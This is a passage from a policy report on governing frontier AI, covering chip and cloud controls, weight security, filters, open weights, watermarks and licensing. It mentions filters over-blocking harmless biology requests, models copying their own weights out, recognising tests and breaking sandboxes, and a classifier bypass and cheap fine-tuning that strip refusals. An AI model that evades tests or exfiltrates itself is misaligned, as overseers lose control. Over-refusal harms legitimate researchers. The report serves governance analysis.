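In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those that trained large models with potential for malicious hacking. The department had not finalised the rule when Biden left office a year later. The defence bill's licence requirement for remote access would go further, because officials could refuse a customer. It would also depend on identity checks, since a cloud company can't apply for a licence for a customer it hasn't identified. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government needs customer checks even to enforce its existing rules.

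Cloud checks have a good chance of covering most of the market, because five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute. The remaining 29% is harder to cover. A small provider in a country with weak enforcement may not check its customers closely, and may itself be part of the scheme, as prosecutors allege of Megaspeed. A customer can also spread a training run across several providers so that each sees only a modest order, and only an agency that receives reports from all of them could add the orders together.

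Banning all Chinese cloud customers would push some of them to smugglers or to Huawei, and American officials would know less about what they are doing. A cloud company can also cut off a customer within minutes, while nobody can recall a chip once it is in China. This is a reason to begin with identity checks and reports, and refuse service only to customers that pose a specific risk.

### Checking where a chip is

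Engineers could build some of these checks into the chips. The simplest feature would confirm a chip's location by measuring how long the chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends the signed number back, and the server times the reply.

Light travels about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond. If the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the signal spends at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. It may be much closer, since cables rarely run straight and network equipment adds delays. An owner can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it seem nearer, because no signal can travel faster than light.

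For example, a company might say that its chips are in southern Malaysia. If a chip replied to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it could not be in mainland China, which is well over 1,500 kilometres away. This is true even if the owner used a radio link, in which signals travel about 300 kilometres per millisecond instead of 200. If the reply took 40 milliseconds, the chip could be in either Malaysia or China. Countries therefore need servers close to where the chips are supposed to be.

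This feature would have made the alleged replica servers useless, because a fake server has no secret key to sign the reply with. But a smuggler could extract the key from a real chip and put it on an ordinary computer near the trusted server, or could disconnect the chip. Lawmakers would have to specify what happens when a chip stops responding, and an automatic shutdown would disable the chips of some honest owners because of a network fault.

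Reuters reported in December 2025 that Nvidia had built and privately demonstrated software that estimates which country a chip is in. The software uses security features already in the chip and the delay in its communication with Nvidia's servers. Customers could choose whether to install it, so it could help an honest data centre keep track of its chips, but a smuggler would leave it off.

Security research from October 2025 shows why lawmakers should be careful about relying on such features. In an attack called TEE.fail, researchers used equipment costing less than $1,000 to read the traffic between a server's processor and its memory. They extracted secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove that they are running protected software. The keys also let them undermine the proof that an Nvidia chip was running in a protected set-up, although they didn't extract keys from the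 Nvidia chip itself. The attack required physical access to the server, which a smuggler would have. Chip designers can make such attacks harder, but a feature that stops remote hackers may still fail against the chip's owner.

### Measuring how a chip is used

A chip could also count the operations it performs and send officials a signed total. Under a stricter proposal, known as offline licensing, the chip would stop working after a set number of operations unless it received new permission. A chip that performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second would use up an allowance of 10^21 operations in about 29 days. A smuggled chip would be worth little once its allowance ran out.

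Simple counts don't distinguish between training a model and running one for customers. Officials would also need details such as how many chips are working together and how much data they exchange. With offline licensing, thieves who stole the key that issues permissions could unlock every chip, and if the issuing system failed, hospitals and banks could lose services they depend on. Metering that only reports use is less powerful, but mistakes in it would do much less harm.

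### Verifying a training run

To enforce a rule about training, inspectors need to know what a developer did with its chips. In 2023 Yonadav Shavit, a computer scientist then at Harvard, proposed a method in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, whose title refers to a language model from DeepMind. It works as follows:

1. Each chip occasionally stores a digital fingerprint of the weights it is working on. The fingerprint is a short code that nobody can turn back into the weights.
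2. The developer keeps a record of every large training run, including the data, the settings and copies of the model saved along the way.
3. Inspectors choose chips at random, read the stored fingerprints, and ask the developer to match each one to a point in a recorded run.
4. Inspectors repeat short segments of the training to check that the record is genuine.

A fingerprint that matched no record would expose an undeclared run. If 1% of a developer's chips had stored fingerprints from such a run, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of them about 95% of the time. Inspectors could work inside a data centre that both sides trust, so the model and data would never leave it.

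The method depends on a complete list of chips, since a developer could train in secret on chips that inspectors don't know about. Shavit therefore included monitoring of chip sales in his proposal. Repeating the training also may not give exactly the same result, because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. Inspectors have to accept small differences, and a dishonest developer could try to hide false records within them.

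Later work tries to close these gaps. In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023), Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud developed tests for false training records. One test uses the fact that a model tends to do unusually well on data it has just seen. If a saved copy of the model doesn't do unusually well on the data the developer says it had just used, the record is probably false. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes combining security features in chips with separate monitoring devices attached to the chips and information from whistleblowers. The separate devices would help rival governments that don't trust each other's chipmakers.

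All of this is still at the research stage. Even if it worked perfectly, inspectors would learn how much training took place and on what data, but would still have to test the finished model to find out whether it was dangerous.

### Privacy, trade and power

Companies worry that these measures would expose their secrets. The amount of computing power a laboratory rents can reveal when its next model is due, and a list of every large cluster would be valuable to spies and saboteurs. Governments can reduce the risk by collecting figures on total computing use instead of the contents of customers' work, and by exempting small users. A register would still need excellent security, because a breach could do real damage.

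In August 2025, shortly after Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible hidden controls in its H20 chip, the company argued that hackers could exploit a kill switch. This is a strong argument against remote shutdown but a weak one against location checks, which report where a chip is without giving anyone control over it.

Nvidia also argues that export controls give the Chinese market to Huawei. The lost sales are large, but Huawei can't make enough chips to meet demand, so for the next few years Chinese buyers who can't get Nvidia chips will often have to go without. Selling more chips wouldn't necessarily keep China dependent on American technology either, since Beijing restricted H20 imports after Washington had allowed them again. Nvidia's argument is stronger for the longer term, because a guaranteed home market helps Huawei pay for better chips.

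China could also retaliate. When Congress moved to include the three chip bills in July, Beijing condemned them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). It had already restricted exports of rare earths in 2025, which manufacturers need for magnets and many electronic parts. Epoch AI estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the US to disruptions in the supply of semiconductors, so a dispute limited to chips would probably hurt China more. But Beijing could retaliate in other sectors, and American allies with large sales to China would bear some of the cost.

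The hardest objection to answer is that whoever controls access to chips can decide which countries and companies get to build advanced AI, and could use that power against political opponents or commercial rivals. Supporters reply that a handful of companies already control most of the world's chips, with little public oversight. Registers and customer checks would give governments a better view of those companies without stopping anyone from buying chips. Export controls, however, deliberately keep computing power with those who already have it. Countries restricted by US export controls have no vote on them and little chance to appeal.

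## Duties on security, release and use

Controls on chips affect who can train a frontier model. After training, regulators can still set conditions on how the developer stores the weights, who can use the model, and what they can do with it. Companies developed most of these measures themselves, and few laws yet require any particular one.

### Protecting the weights

A model with 400 billion parameters takes up about 800 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so a thief could carry it away on one portable drive. Possible thieves include hobbyists, criminals hoping to sell the files or demand a ransom, disloyal employees, rival companies and foreign intelligence agencies. A model could also copy its own weights to a computer outside its developer's control.

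The usual guide to defending model weights against attackers is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from RAND, an American research institute. In it, Nevo, Karpur and colleagues define five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker a developer could probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, a few days, $1,000 |
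| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, a few weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | A crime syndicate or an insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency on a routine operation | 100 professionals, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | A top state agency on a priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion |

The report also identifies 38 ways to steal weights and estimates which attackers could manage each, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. Strong passwords and prompt software updates will stop most amateurs but not a bribed engineer. Stopping the engineer requires the developer to keep the weights on a few closely watched machines and have a second person approve any copying. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, notes that weights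 are sometimes still stored on researchers' own computers and laptops.

Engineers can also make a large model slow to steal over a network by limiting how fast data can leave the data centre, though this doesn't stop someone from carrying out a copy on a drive. At 100 kilobytes a second, which is enough for a good deal of text, an 800-gigabyte model would take about three months to leak.

Companies would probably need government help to reach level 5. The first version of *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, published in 2026, begins to turn that level into requirements for data centres. Stricter security slows research because engineers work with the weights every day, so it makes sense to demand more of it for more dangerous models. The protection has to be in place before training finishes, because a thief can steal a partly trained model too.

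Current law requires much less than level 5. A large developer covered by SB 53 must describe how it secures unreleased weights and follow that description, but it can choose any security level. The EU's Code of Practice sets a minimum of roughly level 3. Kodama and Chen explain that a signatory must name the attackers it intends to keep out, and that these must include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state. The developer must also name any other attackers it expects, so the level of security required depends largely on whether it admits to expecting a foreign intelligence agency.

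A RAND study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical, health-care and other industries identifies four things such rules need: a capable institution in charge, requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. SB 53 is weak on requirements and checks, and its security provision covers only model weights. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* deals with the know-how behind a model, which is harder to contain than weights because an employee can pass some of it on in a short conversation. A rival with enough chips could use that know-how to train a similar model without stealing any files.

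### Releasing a model in stages

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a small group first and widens access while learning how people use it. OpenAI did this in 2019 with GPT-2, publishing larger and larger versions between February and November while it looked for signs of misuse. A developer can also indefinitely restrict a model's most dangerous abilities to approved users.

Anthropic combined the two approaches in 2026. It first gave its Mythos models to a small group of partners for defensive security work, and later added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a single model in two versions. Anyone can use Fable 5.2, which has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that defend computer systems or do biomedical research can apply for Mythos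 5.2, which costs the same and answers more of their questions.

The safeguards seem to hinder most users little. On a test of scientific research tasks, the general version scored 74.6% and the restricted one 75.3%, and Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* attributes such gaps to tasks where the safeguards intervened. An average like this can hide serious disruption to the work of a few people, such as virologists.

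Restricted access depends on the developer's security. Both versions use the same weights, so a thief who got into Anthropic's servers would have the unrestricted model. Restricting access also gives the developer power over other businesses. A software company with access to Mythos can find and repair flaws in its products before a competitor that Anthropic turned down can, and the frontier AI laws now in force give the competitor no right to appeal.

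The EU's Code of Practice gives examples of measures a signatory can take, such as staged access, filtering requests and initially withholding the model's weights. Under SB 53, each large developer chooses its measures in its own safety framework.

### The same question from two customers

Suppose two people ask a model, in identical words, how chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that causes fever and severe pain, might mutate to escape antibodies. One is a university researcher who wants to design a vaccine that keeps working. The other opened an account an hour ago and has given only an email address.

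The request first goes through a filter, usually a smaller AI model called a classifier, which checks users' questions and the main model's answers. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), when Fable 5's classifier detects a question about virology, toxicology or molecular design, it passes the question to Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. The researcher and the stranger get the same treatment at this point, because the classifier doesn't take into account who is asking.

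With user checks, the developer can treat them differently. It can confirm the researcher's identity, ask the university whether she works there, and find out whether her laboratory can handle the virus safely. Under its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI considers an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting it a less restricted service. The developer can limit the researcher's approval to biology, so that it doesn't unlock help with hacking.

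The stranger may well be a student, so banning him for one question would be excessive. The developer can give him the weaker model's answer and monitor the account. Over the next two weeks, he might ask how laboratories obtain the virus and how they grow it, then use a second account with the same payment card to ask how suppliers vet their customers. Each question has an innocent explanation, but together they would justify review by a person, who could suspend both accounts or call the police.

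A scientific career doesn't prove good intentions. *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that the company's systems blocked a request for help with a grant application for research on how chikungunya spreads and evades immunity. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* notes that work on a new vaccine can look much like work on a weapon, and that the company chose to be overly cautious. An attacker could also steal an honest researcher's password. Approved accounts therefore need monitoring too, perhaps more than other accounts, because they can do more damage.

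Monitoring requires the developer to keep records of what customers ask. Anthropic retains Mythos users' data for 30 days by default, which a hospital or a drug company with trade secrets may dislike. Anthropic is introducing a system that runs the automated checks on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. That would protect secrets better but might make it harder for a human investigator to follow up on a warning.

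Regulators also have to give companies time to build identity checks. When the US government barred foreign nationals from Anthropic's newest models in June 2026, the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, so it suspended the models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

### How strict a filter should be

A filter can fail by letting a dangerous request through or by blocking a harmless one, and reducing one kind of mistake usually increases the other. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, so that an attacker who gets slightly past the filter still hasn't reached anything dangerous. It calls this a safety margin.

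Even an accurate filter can wrongly block many people, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose 100 out of 10 million biology requests are dangerous, and a filter catches 99% of them while wrongly blocking 1% of the others. It would stop 99 dangerous requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so almost all the requests it blocked would be harmless.

In June 2026, Amazon researchers got around Fable 5's filters. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks this technique in over 99% of cases but also flags ordinary programming work more often. The company maintains that the technique gave access only to routine defensive work, since every weaker model it tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it also says government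 testers agreed that its safeguards were extraordinarily strong. The 99% figure applies to one known technique and doesn't show how well the classifier would block a new one.

Companies and officials have no agreed way to distinguish a trivial bypass from a serious one, and they have had good reason to want one since June. Anthropic is drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. It would score each bypass on how much it lets an attacker do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use and how easily other people could find it. A regulator could use the scale to set deadlines for repairs. The regulator would need its own testers to check the scores, because a developer would be grading the failures of its own product.

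### What monitoring catches and what it costs

Developers find serious misuse. Anthropic analysed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, a subset of the accounts it banned in that period. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and biological misuse.

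These figures show that monitoring catches some people, but nobody knows how many it misses. A banned user can also open a new account or go to a competitor. Anthropic shares intelligence with other companies and the authorities when it thinks this is appropriate, but a regulator could require such sharing in the worst cases.

Apart from one case of distillation, none of the misuse in the September report involved Fable or Mythos models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Strict safeguards may explain this, but so may limited opportunity. Fable 5 came out in June, less than three months before the reporting period ended, and few people had access to Mythos.

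The burden on legitimate users is easier to see. Fable 5 blocked almost all biology questions at launch. In August, Anthropic retrained the classifier, which cut biology requests diverted to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. People asking about symptoms or laboratory results benefited most. Fable 5 remained unavailable for professional biology and drug development, and Anthropic told academic biologists and chemists that they would have to keep using its less capable Opus models for now.

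By November the trade-off had improved again. Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and the company considers the model's safeguards as strong as its predecessor's (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). If that is right, developers can relieve much of the burden with more precise filters, without accepting more risk. But all these numbers come from the company that makes the filters, and they measure blocked requests rather than delayed research.

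OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers. It offers special access to select institutions that already have service agreements with the company, so a scientist at a small institute or in a poor country could easily miss out. A law that requires filters could also require developers to publish how often they block people, decide applications for access within a fixed time and let applicants appeal.

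### When anyone can download the model

Most of these duties assume that the developer controls access to the model. An open-weight release removes that control.

| Duty | If the developer keeps the weights | If the developer publishes the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Weight security | Applies for as long as the model exists | Pointless after publication |
| Staged release | The developer can narrow access again | The last stage is irreversible |
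| User checks | Can cover every account | Can cover only the first people to download it |
| Monitoring | Can cover all use | Can cover only use through hosting companies |
| Filters | Run on the developer's servers | Users can leave them out |

Training a model to refuse dangerous requests doesn't solve the problem either. In 2023 Simon Lermen and colleagues spent less than $200 on further training that removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2-Chat, a leading open-weight model at the time. Removing dangerous material from the training data is harder to undo, because a user then has to supply the missing knowledge, but AISI's work on protein models suggests that further training may undo this too.

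The main argument for restricting open-weight releases is that nobody can reverse them. A developer that discovers after release that its hosted model can help a novice make a virus can change the filter that afternoon, but if it has published the weights, the ability remains available for good. That ability also becomes more useful as people find better ways to prompt and extend the model. Those who benefit from the release don't bear the whole risk, since the victims of an attack may live anywhere.

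Defenders of open release reply that regulators should count only the harm a model makes possible beyond what people can already do with search engines, textbooks and other models. By that measure, many open-weight models add little. Anthropic's own tests in June offer some support for this argument. Kimi K2.7 was among the models that reproduced the demonstration from the Amazon report, and its developer, the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has published the weights of earlier Kimi models. Restricting one developer achieves little if an equally capable model is already available for download. But the argument gets weaker as models improve, and it does not help regulators decide about the first open model with a dangerous new ability.

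Open weights also have benefits that a hosted service can't match. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to anyone, and a university can study how the model works inside. Small companies can build products without a rival's permission. Nobody can take the model away from people who have downloaded it, either. After the American order in June, customers around the world lost access to Fable 5 for almost three weeks, which gives foreign governments good reason to prefer a model they can keep. A ban on open releases would make everyone depend more on a few American companies.

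The two sides disagree less about today's typical open-weight model than about who bears the burden of proof. Supporters of openness want evidence of serious added harm before the government intervenes, while their opponents want evidence of safety before a developer publishes a model's weights, which is irreversible. The supporters' position is sensible for a model that writes poems and ordinary code. For a model that might help kill thousands of people, it is reasonable to expect the developer to test a version with the safeguards removed and extra training added, as an attacker would, and to offer the model as a hosted service for some months before publishing it. Developers in other countries could ignore such a rule, but it would still give defenders time to prepare if the restricted models were ahead of the ones people could download elsewhere.

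The EU's AI Act exempts developers of free and open-source models from some paperwork, including the technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Models whose licences forbid commercial use don't qualify for the exemption. It also doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk. Their developers have the same duties to test the model, reduce its risks and report incidents as developers that keep their weights private.

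The act doesn't prohibit publishing the weights of such a model. But a signatory of the Code of Practice has to justify the remaining risk, which is harder once the weights are public because it can't rely on filters or monitoring. The code also excuses signatories from protecting a model that is less capable than one anyone can already download. This is logical, since few people would have reason to steal the weaker model, but one company's open release can therefore lower the security required of all the others.

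SB 53 has no special rules for open-weight models. A developer that publishes one must produce the same transparency report as any other developer. Its duty to secure the weights ends on publication, because that duty covers only unreleased weights.

### Labels for AI-made content

Filters and user checks are meant to stop a model from producing dangerous content. Labels apply to content that the model is allowed to produce but that might mislead people about where it came from. There are four main ways to identify such content.

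A visible notice, such as a caption under a video, tells the audience directly. Anyone can crop it out.

Signed metadata is a note inside a file that records how the file was made or edited. The software adds a cryptographic signature, which becomes invalid if anyone alters the note. Most large companies use an open standard called C2PA. Signed metadata is easy to check but also easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without the note.

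A hidden mark, or watermark, is part of the content itself. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains a method for text that Google DeepMind published in 2024:

1. A language model writes one word at a time, and often several words would do equally well, such as "grey" and "overcast" for a cold day. Normally a random number settles the choice.
2. With a watermark, a secret key and the few preceding words settle it instead. The result still looks random to a reader.
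3. Someone with the key can later check whether the words agree with it more often than they would by chance.

Suppose a passage has 200 places where two words would do equally well. Text without the watermark would match the key in about 100 of them. If watermarked text still matched in 150 after some editing, chance alone would almost never produce that result. With only ten such places, about one passage in 18 without the watermark would match in eight or more, so the test proves very little about a short message.

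The method works badly on facts and computer code, where often only one word is right. A complete rewrite removes the mark. A watermark also can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that a press release written by people could carry an AI mark after Claude had tidied it up. Anthropic replies that light proofreading leaves too few of Claude's words for the mark to be detected. But a translation by Claude carries the full mark, even if a person wrote the original.

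Detection software has no key and estimates from style whether a model wrote a text, so it can be applied to text from any model. But it can also produce false positives on human writing. In 2023 Stanford researchers found that seven detectors wrongly flagged more than half of a set of English essays by non-native speakers. Detectors have changed since then, but a teacher or editor still shouldn't treat a detector's result as proof.

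### Labelling rules in Europe and China

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has applied since 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that supply generative AI systems, must mark audio, images, video and text so that software can recognise them as AI-made. Deployers must tell the public when they use a deepfake, which the European Commission describes as content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely seem authentic. They must also disclose when AI has written text that informs the public about matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. That exception suits newspapers, but a website could also claim it after only a quick look at each article.

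Systems already on the market before August had until 2 December to comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article in the Chinese financial news outlet Yicai (高, 2026), notes that this grace period covered only providers' machine-readable marks. Deployers had to disclose deepfakes from August. Since 2 December, the EU has also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexually explicit content about people without their consent, harms that a label would not remedy.

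About 190 organisations had signed the voluntary code by the end of July, which gives them a recognised way to show compliance. The maximum fines are the same as for breaches of the rules on general-purpose models. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and many countries were slow to prepare. According to 高, by March only eight member states had told the Commission which office would be their single contact point for market surveillance.

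China's rules started earlier and require more of online platforms. Since September 2025, services that generate content have had to add a visible label where the content could confuse the public, and a hidden label in the file's metadata that identifies the company. Platforms must check uploaded files for the hidden label and, if they find one, tell viewers that the content is AI-made. If there is no hidden label, they must mark the content as possibly AI-made when the uploader says AI made it, and as suspected when they find other traces of AI. Users can ask a service for content without a visible label, but they are then responsible for labelling it, and the service must keep a record for at least six months. The rules forbid maliciously removing or forging labels.

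### Why labels rarely stop a determined deceiver

Labels work well for honest users, such as an advertising agency that wants a standard way to follow the law. They also help with careless users. Someone may forward a picture of a flood without knowing that a model made it, and a platform that reads the metadata can tell everyone who sees it next.

Someone who wants to deceive the public will choose a tool that adds no mark, such as an open-weight model with the marking code deleted, or will get around the mark by photographing the screen or rewriting the text. Voters who received the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire could see no caption and had no software to check for a hidden mark. An investigator might have used a watermark to trace the recording to a company's service, but only after people had heard the message.

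Widespread labelling could make a few fakes more convincing if people start to assume that anything unlabelled is real. Signed metadata partly addresses this because honest people can also use it to vouch for genuine material. Some cameras already sign photographs as they take them. A forger can easily remove a label from a fake but can't easily produce a valid signature from a news agency's camera, so an editor who requires a signature is better protected than one who only looks for signs of AI.

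## Licences, corrective orders and emergency suspension

Labels, filters and user checks apply to models that developers are already allowed to release. A government can also decide whether a model may be released, or reverse that decision later. It can do so through licences, corrective orders and emergency suspensions, which differ in when they apply and who has to prove what.

| Power | What the developer may do at first | Who has the burden of proof | Familiar example |
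|---|---|---|---|
| Licence | Nothing, until officials give permission | The developer, which must show that it meets the conditions | Approval of a new drug |
| Corrective order | Carry on | The authority, which must identify a fault before it can require a specific change | An order to repair a factory's alarm |
| Emergency suspension | Carry on | The authority, which must show that danger is near, often with incomplete evidence | Grounding a type of aircraft after a crash |

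American drug law shows why it matters whether a product can be sold by default. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative, in the United States. A new drug could then go on sale after 60 days unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. Frances Kelsey, the FDA's reviewer, had no proof that the drug was dangerous, but she kept it off the market by repeatedly returning the application as incomplete. Thalidomide caused severe birth defects in around 10,000 children, nearly all of them in other countries. In 1962 Congress changed the law so that a company can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it, which means a reviewer with doubts can withhold approval without having to find a technicality.

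### Licensing a company, a training run or a release

A company licence works much like a banking licence. Officials check the developer's security, staff and monitoring, and can revoke the licence if standards slip. This covers risks from theft and internal use as well as from public products, but officials don't assess individual models.

Officials grant a training permit before the model exists, so they can examine the planned size of the training run, the protection of the weights and the developer's plan for testing during training, but not the model itself. If a dangerous ability appears halfway through, the developer already has permission to continue. The permit would therefore need to include checkpoints where the developer must stop and test the model before continuing.

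Officials deciding whether to grant a release licence can test the finished model, so they have the best evidence, but they also get it last. By then the developer's staff may have used the model for months, and a thief may have copied it.

American nuclear regulators have traditionally used two of these stages, with one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to run it. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a model can attack servers before it is released, whereas a reactor can't melt down before it is fuelled.

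### The case for licensing

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a US Senate committee that a new agency should license AI work above a certain level of capability. The argument for licensing depends on three premises.

One reason to require approval in advance is that some harm can't be undone. A fine does nothing for the victims of an epidemic, and no order can retrieve weights that thousands of people have downloaded. This is a good reason to decide beforehand whether a developer may publish the weights of a model with a dangerous new ability. It is a weaker reason to license every hosted model, since the developer can withdraw those within hours, although serious harm can occur in that time.

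Another premise is that developers know much more about their models than officials do. When an authority has to find a fault before it can act, its ignorance helps the developer. Under licensing, that ignorance works against the developer, which gets no permission until it hands over the evidence. But officials still have to understand it, and an agency that can't may end up relying on the applicant's experts. The US aviation regulator let Boeing employees do much of the certification work for the 737 MAX, which it approved in 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a flight-control system that the regulator had not fully understood pushed the nose down.

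The shakiest premise is that tests can predict which models are dangerous. The 2025 trial with novices could not settle whether AI doubled their success in a laboratory, and models increasingly recognise when somebody is testing them. Licensing can still be worthwhile with poor tests if the stakes are high enough. Suppose one frontier model in 100 would cause a disaster if released, and the tests catch 80% of dangerous models but also fail 10% of safe ones. Out of 100 models, a licensing office would hold up about ten safe ones and have an 80% chance of stopping the dangerous one. If each needless delay cost $2 billion, licensing would pay for itself when the disaster would cost more than about $25 billion:

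10 × $2 billion ÷ 0.8 = $25 billion

A severe pandemic would cost far more than that, and most data thefts would cost far less. Nobody knows the real numbers. The error rates are especially hard to estimate because testers have no set of models known to be catastrophic to check their tests against.

Officials who doubt the tests could instead make a licence depend on things they can inspect, such as security and monitoring. That favours licensing the company over approving each release.

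### What drug approval has in common with AI

In *An FDA for AI? Pitfalls and Plausibility of Approval Regulation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written extensively about the FDA, and Carson Ezell examine whether FDA-style approval could work for frontier AI. They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must run a minimum set of experiments on its product, and the government's permission depends at least partly on those experiments. They find that AI fits this system badly in four ways.

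An AI model is hard to define as a product because its developer can retrain it, connect it to new tools or loosen its filters after approval, whereas a drug is a fixed molecule. The harms are also deeply uncertain. Drug reviewers know roughly which organs to watch, but nobody can list everything a frontier model might do or assign a probability to each possibility.

AI can also harm people who don't use it. A bad drug mostly injures the patients who take it, so a trial that follows patients will often reveal the harm. A trial that followed a chatbot's users would not find the victims of a cyberattack that one of them carried out. Finally, many companies share the work of building, adapting and selling an AI product, so an approval that covers only one of them may miss the company that creates the danger.

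Carpenter and Ezell think governments could overcome some of the problems with approval by learning from other kinds of AI regulation and improving the tests. Doing this before requiring approval is sensible, provided that nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

Drug law also requires a company to notify the FDA before it first gives an experimental drug to people, and the agency has 30 days to stop the trial. A similar rule would suit AI rather well. It would apply before a developer connected a new model to its own systems, long before release.

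### Large firms, delay and false assurance

Critics worry that licensing would protect the companies that already have licences, and Altman's support for the idea did little to reassure them. The cost of applying is probably a minor problem if the law covers only developers that spend $1 billion or more on AI. The power to refuse a licence is a bigger problem, since an official could use it to favour a friend or punish an opponent. Published criteria, a deadline for each decision and a right of appeal would limit this, but an agency judging something as unsettled as AI safety will always have a lot of discretion.

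Delay is another serious drawback of licensing. The FDA aims to finish a standard review of a new drug about ten months after accepting the application. If the compute used for frontier models keeps growing fivefold a year, it would grow almost fourfold during such a review, and the model might be out of date when it reached the public. Defenders of computer systems would also wait longer for better tools. Officials could shorten the delay by reviewing evidence during training and by letting a small group of customers use the model first. Neither measure would help much if developers in other countries did not have to wait.

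A licence can also give false assurance. Airlines and passengers trusted the 737 MAX partly because regulators had certified it. An AI licence would be less misleading if it expired after a year, named the uses it covered and lapsed when the developer made a major change to the model. Even so, many customers would probably read it as a promise that the model is safe.

Release licences are weakest at controlling internal use. A developer that can't sell a powerful model while it waits for permission has more reason to use it in-house. A release licence would not have applied to the research model behind most of July's attack on Hugging Face. A company licence or a training permit would have, but officials would still have needed to notice that the test environment was unsafe.

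### Does any country require approval?

No frontier AI law in force in the EU, the United States or China requires permission to train a model. European law also leaves the initial decision to put a system on the market to the company. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner responsible for technology, has said that a company should not put a system on the market if it calls that system very dangerous, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026).

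China comes closest to licensing, because its filing scheme for generative AI works in practice as a release licence for public services. Officials look for rather different things from what Western supporters of licensing have in mind. A technical standard from February 2024 listed 31 risks, many of them about content, such as undermining state power, discrimination and leaks of personal data. Among other tests, a company had to put at least 1,000 questions to its model and get acceptable answers to at least 90%.

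The scheme shows that a government can require clearance without stopping an industry, since the regulator had cleared hundreds of services by early 2025. It is poor evidence on whether licensing would prevent a catastrophe, because it exempts internal models and because a model can give the political answers officials want and still be very good at hacking.

### The EU's powers, step by step

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers cover any company that offers such a model in the EU, wherever the company has its headquarters (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). They range from asking companies questions to removing a model from the market.

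1. **Information requests.** The AI Office asks for documents or answers. If a company ignores the first request, the Commission can send another and then fine the company for not responding, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. A false, incomplete or misleading answer can also bring a fine.
2. **Model evaluation.** The Commission can demand access to a model and test it, or appoint experts to do so. It can use this power when documents don't settle whether the developer is complying, or to investigate a systemic risk.
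3. **Required changes.** The Commission can tell a developer to meet a duty it has neglected or to reduce a risk. This is a corrective order. To require risk reduction, the Commission must first have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk.
4. **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** A restriction might keep a model from some customers. Withdrawal stops further supply, and recall is meant to reach the copies or services that customers already have.

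Cornelißen (2026) explains in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that before ordering changes, the Commission will usually hold a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments. The Commission can then make those commitments binding. This is often quicker than a dispute because the developer knows best how to repair its own product, but it also lets the developer propose the cheapest repair.

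The articles that create these powers contain no separate fast procedure for emergencies, so the powers are better suited to making a developer fix weak security than to stopping a model that is already attacking hospitals.

The Commission also depends on hearing about problems. 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained after the attack on Hugging Face that the EU had learned of it from a company's blog post. Alongside its new powers, the Commission opened channels for complaints from the public and from companies that build products on someone else's model.

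### How the EU has used them

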